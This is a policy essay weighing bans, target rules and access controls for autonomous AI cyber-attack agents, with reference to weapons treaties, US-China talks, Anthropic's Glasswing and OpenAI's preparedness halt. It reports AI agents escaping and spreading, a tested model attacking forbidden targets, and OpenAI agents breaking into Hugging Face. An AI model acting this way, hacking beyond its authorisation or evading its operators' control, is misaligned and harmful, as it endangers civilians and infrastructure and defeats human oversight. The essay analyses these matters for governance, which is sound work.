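Most of this is also true of biological weapons, which are cheaper than nuclear weapons, easier to deny using, and very hard to inspect for, but governments banned them. Dubber and Lazar consider only the comparison with nuclear weapons, which is the least favourable one for a ban.

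Their main example of a leak also supports a ban. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. North Korea's WannaCry and Russia's NotPetya both used one of them. These attackers had the tool because a more capable state had built it, stored it and failed to protect it. If states built fewer autonomous agents, there would be fewer to steal, and that would help even against criminals who would ignore a treaty. A ban also need not make states complacent about defence. The United States has spent billions on defences against germ weapons while belonging to a treaty that bans them.

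Dubber and Lazar's premises therefore support a ban more than their conclusion does. But those premises support banning only agents that can spread, not every autonomous attacker. An agent that can run only on its owner's servers cannot spread, and the ability to spread is what makes their scenario catastrophic.

### A treaty text that assigns responsibility

Nayak and colleagues have drafted treaty language on autonomous cyber weapons, but it does not forbid anything. Under their draft, a state that authorises deploying such a weapon is responsible for the harm the weapon's autonomous actions cause, even if no person chose the target. The state can escape responsibility only by proving both that the weapon passed the draft's test of human control when it was deployed and that the harm came from an action outside the weapon's programmed limits.

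The rule binds only states that deploy these weapons, so it doesn't apply to criminals or companies. Nayak and colleagues leave Colonial Pipeline out of their case studies partly because the attackers were not working for a state. Mia Mottley's demand that an AI laboratory pay when its agent hacks a bank would need a different rule.

They chose state responsibility because blaming individuals is difficult when a machine picks the target. Criminal law usually requires a person who intended the crime, and there may not be one. Under the law of state responsibility, whatever a state's military does counts as an act of the state, so a victim need not prove that an officer directed the particular attack.

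It is harder to hold a state responsible when it acts through a proxy, because the victim must show that the state had "effective control" of the operation. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that paying, equipping and organising a force, and even choosing its targets, did not meet this test. A government could therefore avoid liability by giving its cyber agent to a proxy, which is one of the things Dubber and Lazar most want to prevent.

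The draft also covers harm that an agent causes "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation", so it may not cover an agent that breaks out of those parameters, which is the event that campaigners fear most. The general law is stricter, because a state is responsible for its officials even when they exceed their orders. A better draft would make the state responsible for its agent whether or not the agent stayed within its authorisation.

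Nayak and colleagues make two further proposals, both of which assume that states will field these weapons. One would require a legal review by a panel that includes outside experts, and the findings would have to be filed with the Red Cross within 90 days of the weapon being ready. The other would require a legislative vote before a state deployed a weapon that is permitted to attack civilian targets. They calculate that no system they studied has enough human control to be used against a wholly civilian target, so it is strange to provide a procedure for approving such a weapon.

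The liability text would work better as the penalty clause of a ban than as a substitute for one. Even then, it would need a court whose authority the accused state accepts. Nayak and colleagues studied eleven operations, each publicly attributed to a state by governments or security companies, and found almost no compensation or legal consequences.

### Broad and narrow bans

The broadest possible ban would cover all AI-enabled offence, and the narrowest would cover only the release of agents above some level of capability.

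Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight other experts come close to the broad version in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*. They list the red line "No breaking into computer systems", which would bind an AI system even when a person asked it to break in. Their line on physical attacks allows a possible exception for regulated military uses, but this one does not, so taken literally, the list might let an army's AI attack people but not hack computers. However, they stress that listing a red line does not mean they want it in regulation.

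The 2024 Beijing statement by IDAIS is somewhat narrower, because it covers only systems that can carry out seriously damaging attacks on their own. The research organisation FAR.AI says in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that the signatories want to prohibit developing such systems. If that is right, the signatories have come closer than any other prominent group to asking for a ban on the whole category.

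IDAIS scientists met again in London in April 2026 and called on states to recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports their warning that groups with limited technical skill could have some state-level means of attack within a year. If they are right, a treaty that restrained only armies would leave much of the danger unaddressed.

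The narrow version is the Global Call's example, the ban on "uncontrolled release".

The version of the ban that best fits the biological comparison would prohibit anyone, including a state, from building or deploying an agent that chooses its own targets and spreads to new networks by itself. A ban on all AI-enabled offence would be too broad, since it would cover a spy who asks a chatbot to translate a stolen letter. As programmers use AI for more of their work, it would come to prohibit almost all hacking by states, and no major power would sign it. A ban on release alone would leave out military agents.

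Support for a ban on the whole category is thin even among people who favour red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed-door meeting in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines. Participants named AI systems built to plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own as an unacceptable risk. But neither of the two red lines listed under cyber would forbid an offensive agent. One concerns secret communication between AI systems, and the other concerns outside models' access to sensitive data and infrastructure. Participants broadly preferred gradual steps through existing laws and coalitions to waiting for an ambitious treaty.

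### What the weapons treaties achieved

The Call's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, cites several treaties as evidence that such agreements are possible. Four of them ban a whole class of weapon. One of these, the 2017 treaty against nuclear weapons, has no nuclear-armed members, so the other three are a better test.

| Treaty | What it bans | How parties check | Who stayed out |
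|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | Developing, making, storing, acquiring or transferring germs and toxins without a peaceful purpose, or weapons to deliver them | No inspectors; a party can complain to the UN Security Council | Israel; Egypt signed but did not ratify |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (in force 1997) | Developing, making, storing, transferring or using chemical weapons | Declarations, and inspections by a permanent organisation | Egypt and North Korea; Israel signed but did not ratify |
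| Mine Ban Treaty (in force 1999) | Making, storing, transferring or using anti-personnel mines | Annual reports by the parties; no permanent inspectorate | The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and others |

Biological weapons are the closest parallel to cyber agents that spread. A pathogen copies itself, crosses borders and can return to the country that released it, as NotPetya spread back to Russian companies. Small laboratories can work on pathogens, and vaccine research overlaps with weapons research.

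The Biological Weapons Convention's record is mixed. The Soviet Union joined and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme, which Russia admitted in 1992. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and other governments had no right to inspect the site. A treaty on cyber agents could fail in the same way, since software is even easier to hide than a laboratory. But because of the ban, no government now claims a right to own biological weapons, so a state that cheats cannot openly threaten anyone with them. This matters for cyber agents because both motives that Dubber and Lazar describe, coercion and the dead hand, depend on other states knowing that the weapon exists.

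A cyber treaty could allow penetration testing and defensive research, which would address the usual complaint that a ban would forbid useful tools. The biological and chemical weapons treaties make similar allowances by banning purposes rather than substances. Chlorine is legal for treating water but illegal as a weapon, and a vaccine laboratory may keep a dangerous pathogen in amounts that suit its research.

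Purpose is harder to judge in software, though. A tonne of anthrax has no medical use, so the amount alone shows that it is meant as a weapon, but a program's design is better evidence of its purpose than the number of copies. A company that tests a client's network doesn't need an agent that moves into other people's networks, ignores an order to stop, or destroys what it finds, so a ban on building those features would barely hinder defenders. The ban would cover the finished weapon but not the general-purpose model inside it, and a state could keep the permitted version and add the banned features in a crisis.

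Chemical weapons are a poorer match because making them in quantity takes plants, raw materials and storage, all of which inspectors can check. Inspectors have overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, but investigators later found that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. The Future Society reports that several participants in the London session wanted to extend the existing chemical, biological and nuclear treaties to AI through court rulings, because a new treaty might be weaker. Courts can't do the same for cyber weapons because no treaty bans them.

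States do sometimes give up weapons they already own. The United States and Russia held most of the world's declared chemical weapons and destroyed them. The United States also ended its offensive biological programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. But both countries already had nuclear weapons, and American planners doubted that biological weapons would be of much use on a battlefield.

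Cyber operations are different because governments rely on them every day. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation, kept its access to parts of American infrastructure for at least five years. According to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, states make preparations of this kind when they think they can get away with it, and an aggressor might defend destructive cyber operations as a substitute for bombing. American policy is also moving towards using AI agents. Kraprayoon and Ee point out in *When AI runs the operations* that the White House, in its March 2026 cyber strategy, promises to adopt agentic AI for "network defense and disruption".

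States would certainly refuse to give up all AI-enabled cyber offence. A ban on agents that spread by themselves would require them to give up much less, since it would still allow espionage and human-directed operations. The argument that cyber attacks can replace bombing doesn't justify having such an agent, because a weapon that may spread to hospitals in other countries is a bad replacement for a limited strike.

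A weapon is also easier to ban before armies depend on it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which states agreed in 1995, before such lasers were in wide use. The protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, so armies could keep using laser rangefinders. The example is encouraging, but blinding lasers were a minor weapon, and armies lost little by giving them up.

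If the major powers refuse, supporters can point to the Mine Ban Treaty, which smaller states and campaigners won without them. Trade in mines fell sharply, even among countries outside the treaty. Mines also resemble agents in that nobody decides whom they hit, and they can go on killing long after a war. But clearing mines makes a country's own fields safer whatever its neighbours do, while giving up cyber agents still leaves it exposed to American, Russian or Chinese ones. Countries can also abandon a ban when they feel threatened, as Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have done by leaving the mine treaty since 2025 because they fear Russia.

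In October 2026, 163 states voted at the UN for negotiations on autonomous weapons and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). A cyber treaty might begin with a similar coalition, which could stop its members and their companies from building or supplying agents that spread, but couldn't stop the states most able to build them.

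## The case for banning certain targets and requiring human decisions

The second position would leave offensive agents legal, but ban attacks on certain targets and require a person to decide on any seriously damaging attack. It relies on promises that a government might make even if it refuses to give up its cyber agents, such as not aiming them at hospitals.

The researchers who coined the term HACCA think a blanket prohibition is unlikely to succeed soon, because governments want long-running agents for purposes they regard as legitimate, such as spying and disrupting illicit weapons programmes. At a minimum, therefore, they want every state to promise to keep autonomous agents away from civilian targets and critical infrastructure. A president or minister might have to approve high-risk operations based on a written risk assessment. If an agent's task is to destroy physical systems,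 a person should monitor it throughout and be able to override it immediately.

A rule about conduct also avoids the problem of classifying software. An agent that tests a hospital's network with permission would break the rule if it later shut the hospital down, even though its code hadn't changed. But the rule does nothing about the dangers of owning an agent, such as someone stealing it.

### Rules that already exist

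Part of the position's appeal is that much of it is already law, or something close to law.

In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, which the General Assembly endorsed that year. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its international obligations and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its service to the public. The norm applies only to states and is meant for peacetime. A state that ignores it breaks no law unless the same act violates a binding rule. The word "intentionally" is a particular problem with agents. If an agent on a spying mission strays into a water company's network and shuts the company down, its operator can truthfully say that the damage was unintended.

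The duty of due diligence covers some accidents of this sort. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. For AI agents, a state would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm abroad, including harm from agents run by private companies. If an American laboratory's agent hacked a bank in Barbados, Barbados could argue that the American government had known of the danger and done too little. But the United States and Britain have questioned whether due diligence is a binding rule for cyber operations. The duty also falls on the government, so it wouldn't make the laboratory pay.

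The law is much stricter in an armed conflict. The principle of distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. These rules bind armed groups as well as states, and courts can try individuals for serious violations. Hospitals have special protection, but a power grid that supplies a military base may be a lawful target, so a ban on all attacks on critical infrastructure would go beyond existing law. Many of the rules apply only to "attacks", and states disagree on whether that term covers an operation that disables a system without physically damaging it.

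Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states belong to the protocol, including China and Russia. The United States does not, although it reviews weapons under its own policy. An agent designed to cause damage would probably need a review, but Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method or require states to publish the results. A single review may also go out of date, because an agent can behave differently once its developer replaces the underlying model. Periodic recertification, which the HACCA researchers recommend, would help.

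| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies | Main gap for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN norm of 2015 | No one legally | Peacetime | Unintended damage |
| Due diligence | States, though some dispute it for cyber operations | Mainly peacetime | Harm the state could not have foreseen |
| Distinction and proportionality | All parties to a conflict | Armed conflict | Operations that don't count as attacks |
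| Article 36 review | Parties to Additional Protocol I | Before a state adopts a new weapon | Spying tools, and agents that change after review |

Espionage falls largely outside these rules. International law doesn't prohibit it as such, and an agent that only copies files isn't damaging infrastructure or attacking anyone. Covert action, which a government keeps secret and intends to deny, is mainly a matter for domestic law. In the United States, the president must approve it and inform Congress. But an intelligence agency that sabotages a railway during a war has the same duties as the army, so the HACCA researchers oversimplify when they put covert action outside the law of armed conflict.

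A target ban would be especially hard to apply to preparation for an attack. An intruder who enters a power company's network and waits, as in China's long-running Volt Typhoon operation, has not yet damaged anything. A rule against damage would apply only when the intruder acted, which is too late, but a rule against entry would also prohibit a lot of ordinary spying, so states would be much less willing to sign it.

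### Agents too unreliable to aim

The HACCA researchers also suggest that existing law may already forbid some agents. Their argument has four steps:

1. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks with a weapon that the attacker can't direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires. This is customary law, so it also binds states outside the protocol.
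2. Telling an agent to attack only military targets may not be enough. The instructions may not fit the situation, the agent may depart from them because of flawed training, or the operator may lose control.
3. If the operator expects a high enough chance of this, it cannot really direct the agent.
4. Using the agent would therefore be indiscriminate, whatever target the operator had in mind.

The researchers claim only that such operations "may be" inherently indiscriminate when the anticipated risk is high enough, and they don't say how high that is.

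The strongest reply is that all weapons sometimes fail. A type of missile isn't unlawful just because a few per cent of them miss. Lawyers usually judge a weapon by its normal use, and very few weapons are unlawful in themselves on this test. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice did not conclude that using even nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance. Spread alone doesn't make a program indiscriminate either. Stuxnet infected computers in several countries, but checks in its code kept it from doing much harm outside Iran.

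This reply works against the general claim that autonomous agents are indiscriminate, but it works less well for agents that can escape and spread, which in this respect are closer to germ weapons than to missiles. A missile that misses does its damage once, whereas an escaped agent can keep choosing new targets. If a flaw in the model caused the escape, every copy has the same flaw.

The argument therefore depends on evidence about the particular agent. A commander would struggle to justify using an agent that went after forbidden targets as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did when OpenAI tested it without its production safeguards. Astra's clean result would make its use easier to justify, although the tests only simulated real operations.

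Proportionality may rule out some agents that pass this test. Suppose an operation's military advantage could justify at most ten civilian deaths, and the agent has a 1 per cent chance of escaping and causing 2,000. The expected toll from the risk of escape alone is 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 deaths, which is too many. The law doesn't set such exact limits, and lawyers disagree about how to treat unlikely disasters, but a small chance of escape can still rule out an agent if the possible damage is large.

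Even if the argument succeeded, it would apply only in armed conflict, and most state cyber operations happen outside one. States would still need to agree on a peacetime rule about targets and human decisions.

### Civilians who launch an agent and leave

Civilians might also use agents in a war. Two days after Russia's invasion in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister called for volunteers to join what became the IT Army of Ukraine. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) reports that the group's Telegram channel had about 300,000 subscribers within weeks and that its targets included Russian banks, pharmacies and food delivery services. The Red Cross published eight rules for civilian hackers in 2023, but it cannot enforce them.

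Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Red Cross guidance from 2009, the civilian's act must be likely to cause enough harm, must be designed to help one side at the other's expense, and must cause the harm directly. An act causes harm directly if it does so in one step, or if it is an integral part of a "concrete and coordinated tactical operation" that does. Planting a mine or relaying orders during a drone strike counts as direct participation, but financing or manufacturing weapons normally does not.

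Saito and colleagues apply the last condition to three imaginary hackers. The first writes an attack script with a chatbot's help and runs it. The second approves each step that an agent proposes. Both participate directly. The third gives a team of agents the goal of breaking into a Russian military logistics company's network, starts them and leaves. Over the following hours or days, the agents decide what to attack within the network, how and when.

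The third hacker doesn't fit the guidance. The harm is many steps away from the launch, and there is no operation by other people for the hacker to be part of. By default, the hacker has the same legal status as a weapons researcher, whom the enemy may not attack. It is also unclear when the hacker's participation begins and ends.

Saito and colleagues accept that this result conflicts with the rule's purpose. It may also be avoidable, because the guidance already treats mines and remote cyberattacks as direct, however long the delay. Saito and colleagues answer that a mine or worm carries out decisions a person built into it, while an agent makes its own. But a court could reasonably hold that choosing an enemy and launching an agent against it is a direct act, even if the agent works out the details.

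To measure how much the person decided, they propose a five-level scale:

| Level | What the person fixes at launch | What the system chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Target, method and steps | Nothing significant |
| 2 | Target and type of method | The specific technique |
| 3 | Target | The method |
| 4 | A scope, such as one installation | Targets within it, and methods |
| 5 | An objective | Targets, methods and execution |

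They place the third hacker at level 5, where they think the law no longer works. But that hacker has named the company to attack, which looks more like level 4, where they consider the law strained but still workable. So the problem may be rarer than they suggest. They want cloud platforms to record the level of each deployment, but they admit that these records would miss hackers who run agents on their own machines.

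The scale is useful beyond this legal question, because any rule that requires a human decision has to specify what the human must decide.

### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published two proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both have taken part in an unofficial US-China dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. They warn that a cyber operation might leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The agent responsible might instead have malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fallen under someone else's control.

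Sisson would let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously or to decide by itself to use nuclear weapons, and would add protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the phrase to justify different amounts of autonomy.

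Sisson's rule covers only who decides, so it puts no target off limits. A president could still order an agent to shut down a city's power. "Initiate" might also require very little human involvement. A general who tells an agent to disrupt the enemy's fuel supply has initiated the operation, but the agent chooses which refineries to attack, which is level 5 on the scale above. Requiring a person to choose each target, as at level 3, would be much stricter. Jiang's protected sectors would help by putting some targets off limits, provided that the protections also applied when a human gave the order.

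It may also be hard to keep an agent away from nuclear systems. In a May policy brief, Jiang (2026) warned that cyberattacks on satellites or ground stations could compromise nuclear command and control. An agent ordered to cut off an ordinary army unit might therefore accidentally interfere with nuclear communications. Jiang wrote that the unofficial dialogue had already drawn attention to this overlap but had not affected official policy.

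The hotline is the easiest proposal to agree on, but it may be the least useful in a crisis that lasts minutes. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times, notes that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. A hotline could still help afterwards, by letting one side explain an accident before the other retaliates.

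Other Chinese scholars favour similar limits. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao calls for security red lines that both countries recognise. According to Fudan University, one of Jiang's colleagues there preferred tiered and verifiable guardrails for lethal autonomous weapons to "an abstract call for a total ban". Neither government had publicly endorsed the Sisson and Jiang proposals when they appeared.

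### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping set a precedent for the two governments to build on when they agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). That month CNAS (2026), an American think tank, suggested that the talks address what happens when an AI system launches a cyberattack against the wrong target.

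By September, the United States planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks during Xi's visit, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that before the summit, American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI-related national security incidents. In its account of the summit, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would next meet by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. China's account mentioned continued dialogue and affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control".

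Lonergan describes these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstanding each other. They include no enforcement or verification, and neither country has to give up any weapon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

Trump and Xi met again in China in November. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would meet in Shenzhen and that its aims included keeping human judgement in control and establishing a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The channel agreed in September was evidently not yet in place. Afterwards, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but this was not in any written statement from the talks, according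 to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

If Bessent's account is right, the principle has widened from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general, which would include cyberattacks. But "involved" is a weak word, because an officer who approves whatever the machine recommends is still involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands. The lack of a written text also makes it difficult for either side to accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

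### The UN talks and autonomous weapons

In July 2025, states agreed to replace the UN's temporary working group on rules for state cyber operations with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which was to start work in 2026. It inherits the 2015 norms and decides by consensus. Russia has long wanted a binding cyber treaty, while Western governments have preferred to apply existing law, so a new rule for agents would be hard to agree on.

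The talks on autonomous weapons offer a better model for the content of a rule. Governments have held these talks in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and many support a two-part approach. States would ban weapons that nobody can use in line with the law of armed conflict, such as those whose effects an operator cannot control. They would regulate other autonomous weapons by limiting what they target, where and how long they operate, and how far they may act without human supervision.

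This approach would suit cyber agents well. States could ban agents that spread by themselves or that their operators cannot stop. They could allow other agents only if these stayed away from protected sectors, shut down after a fixed time and had a person choosing the targets. The hardest part would be deciding which agents to ban, and the disagreement about unreliable agents would come up again.

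The talks are unlikely to cover most cyber agents. Their formal subject is lethal autonomous weapons, and the discussion is mainly about systems that find a target and use physical force against it. Some governments object to requiring that the weapons be lethal, but dropping that requirement would not clearly extend the talks to software that shuts down a bank. The case for including a cyberattack that caused an explosion would be stronger. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons explicitly excludes autonomous cyber capabilities.

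The UN and the Red Cross renewed their call for limits ahead of a conference on the convention in Geneva in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to rein in killer robots intensifies as AI weapons advance*. They asked for a mix of bans and restrictions, and called the conference the "clearest path available" to binding rules. They described machines targeting humans as a moral red line, but an agent attacking a power grid does not directly target humans. The United States and Russia both opposed negotiations in October's UN vote, and either could block a treaty at the conference because the convention's members decide by consensus.

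According to the South China Morning Post, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute considers a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now, though he sees broad agreement that humanitarian law applies and that humans must keep control over the use of force. But the United States and China both declined to join a declaration on responsible military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

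### Commercial hacking tools

Rules for armies do little about companies that sell hacking tools to governments. Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to deal with this trade, which includes spyware, exploits and hacking for hire. In April 2025 it produced a voluntary code of practice for states. Under the code, police, intelligence agencies and security testers have legitimate uses for the tools, but governments should regulate sellers, oversee their own agencies' use, and avoid buying from irresponsible companies.

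This applies the conduct-based approach to a market, and states could extend it to AI agents fairly easily. A government could refuse to buy an agent unless the seller showed that the agent stayed within its assigned scope and that the buyer could stop every copy. Large customers have influence over sellers, so this might work faster than a treaty. But China and Russia have not joined the process, and a purchasing rule doesn't affect agents that states build for themselves or that criminals assemble from open-weight models.

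## The case for controlling who has access

By the time a government sets conditions for buying a hacking agent, the agent exists and other customers may already have it. Supporters of access control would act earlier, when a developer decides who may use a new model and what they may do with it. They don't expect anyone to ban the capability, because it comes with general programming skill, and companies and governments want it. But as long as a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can let a bank's security team use it to search for flaws and refuse the same request from a stranger.

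This position is easier to judge than a treaty, because developers and the US government have already tried several versions of it.

### Promote, manage or deny

The most developed proposal for controlling access is "differential access". *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers shape access to AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. Under this proposal, developers would place tighter restrictions on more dangerous capabilities.

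The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes three tiers, which its *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access* defines by risk. The capabilities below are examples of what might go in each tier.

| Tier | Who gets the capability | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access (lower risk) | Everyone, with active encouragement for important defenders | Explaining security alerts and drafting fixes for publicly known flaws | Intruders gain little from it, and many organisations lack staff who can do it |
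| Manage access (medium risk) | Approved users, with certain defenders first | Searching a large program for unknown flaws | The owner of the program can fix what turns up, but an outsider could attack it |
| Deny by default (nation-state level) | A few selected defenders | Building working attacks on a hardened operating system without human help | A single misuse could do enormous damage, and few defenders need the finished attack |

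Even under "deny by default", some users would get the most dangerous capabilities, because Ee and colleagues want developers to put defenders first in every tier. This is the main difference from a ban on the whole category. Capabilities held by a few trusted organisations can still leak, as the NSA's tools did, and adding more trusted users creates more places to steal them from.

A capability restricted to one tier of users will also eventually appear in freely available models. Restricting it then achieves nothing, so a restriction can at most give defenders a head start.

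### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of defenders

Anthropic applied something like deny by default in April 2026, when it announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, attributes the decision to the model's ability to find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities by itself in every major operating system and web browser.

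The model went instead to members of a programme that Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes as a head start for defenders. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software would get access and could use the model to scan their own systems and open-source code.

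Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by early June. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations, on condition that they met its requirements. According to Csernatoni and Pawlak, the new organisations are in fifteen countries.

The 10,000 serious flaws found are the best evidence that a head start helps defenders. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw before an attacker finds it, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who have never heard of the model. But the figure is Anthropic's own, and it counts flaws found, not fixed. Until patches are released and users install them, attackers who stole the list could exploit the flaws on it.

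Anthropic alone decided who counted as a defender. Its choice was reasonable, since the launch partners' software runs on a large share of the world's computers. The choice also suited Anthropic, because four of the partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested in the company or agreed to. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* criticises programmes of this kind because federal agencies and infrastructure operators appear less involved than technology companies, and because developers design the programmes without the classified intelligence that would show whom attackers are targeting.

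OpenAI's trusted access programme is open to a wider group than Glasswing. Vetted companies and independent security professionals can take part, so an independent researcher who would never have been invited into Glasswing could apply. Lawfare reports that qualifying defenders received tiered access to a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. However, a wider programme has to check many more people, and a criminal who poses convincingly as a penetration tester also gets the better tools.

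Neither approach does much for a small water utility. The researchers who coined "differential access" complain in Lawfare that neither company has a concrete strategy for turning access into defence for the organisations that need it most. They are right that these organisations often need something other than access. A utility with one part-time computer technician could not use Mythos Preview even if Anthropic gave it access. It would gain more from secure equipment, or from a government team that scanned its network and stayed to fix the problems, and a developer is poorly suited to provide either.

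Governments could take over deciding which defenders get access. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that the US administration should decide who gets full-strength cyber tools. Under its proposal, federal agencies, infrastructure operators and cleared contractors would get verified and logged access, and other users could be added quickly in a major incident. This would help American utilities but not foreign ones. A hospital in Barbados depends on the same software as a hospital in Boston, but neither Anthropic nor an American agency answers to the government of Barbados.

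### What OpenAI's promise to halt required

Anthropic's decision shows that a company may withhold a model when it wants to. OpenAI had gone further by promising what it would do if a model became too dangerous.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, ties safeguards to the company's cyber levels. A model at High needs strong safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it. At Critical, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards while it is still developing the model, even if it never plans to release it. The framework also requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The Global Call's website quotes this sentence.

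Other developers set thresholds too. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one for models that give people substantial help with high-impact attacks. A model that reaches it triggers tighter security and a review before general release.

The promise to halt is weaker than it looks because OpenAI grades its own models and sets the standard for ending the halt. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide under the oversight of a board committee.

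OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions are sensible, but they still let the least careful developer influence how strong OpenAI's safeguards have to be.

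OpenAI had to act on the promise in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it suspended work in its research clusters that let its most advanced models run code or reach the internet, then gradually resumed that work under stricter controls. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a different model, had reached Critical. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue.

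Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a longer list of delays. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical and declared the safeguards good enough for release.

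On a strict reading, OpenAI didn't keep its promise, because it never completely stopped developing Astra. Some training and testing continued through August under the new controls. The two-week pause was also a response to the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI might have paused even without the threshold.

OpenAI can reply that the halt applies only until it has specified Critical-level controls, and that it began imposing those controls as soon as it could not rule out that level. When it made the designation formal, 25 days after the first announcement, it already considered the controls sufficient. On this reading, the halt never had to begin. If a company can satisfy the rule by finishing its safeguards before its classification, the rule in effect requires safeguards rather than a halt.

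The framework had also implied that an update would come before any model reached Critical. In mid-August, OpenAI was still promising to "evolve" the document, and it designated Astra using the same two tests as in the 2025 version. So OpenAI does not seem to have rewritten the rule before applying it, and it never openly set the rule aside. It followed the general requirement for safeguards during development and treated the instruction to halt as an instruction to pause whatever lacked them, which may be good policy but is less than OpenAI had promised.

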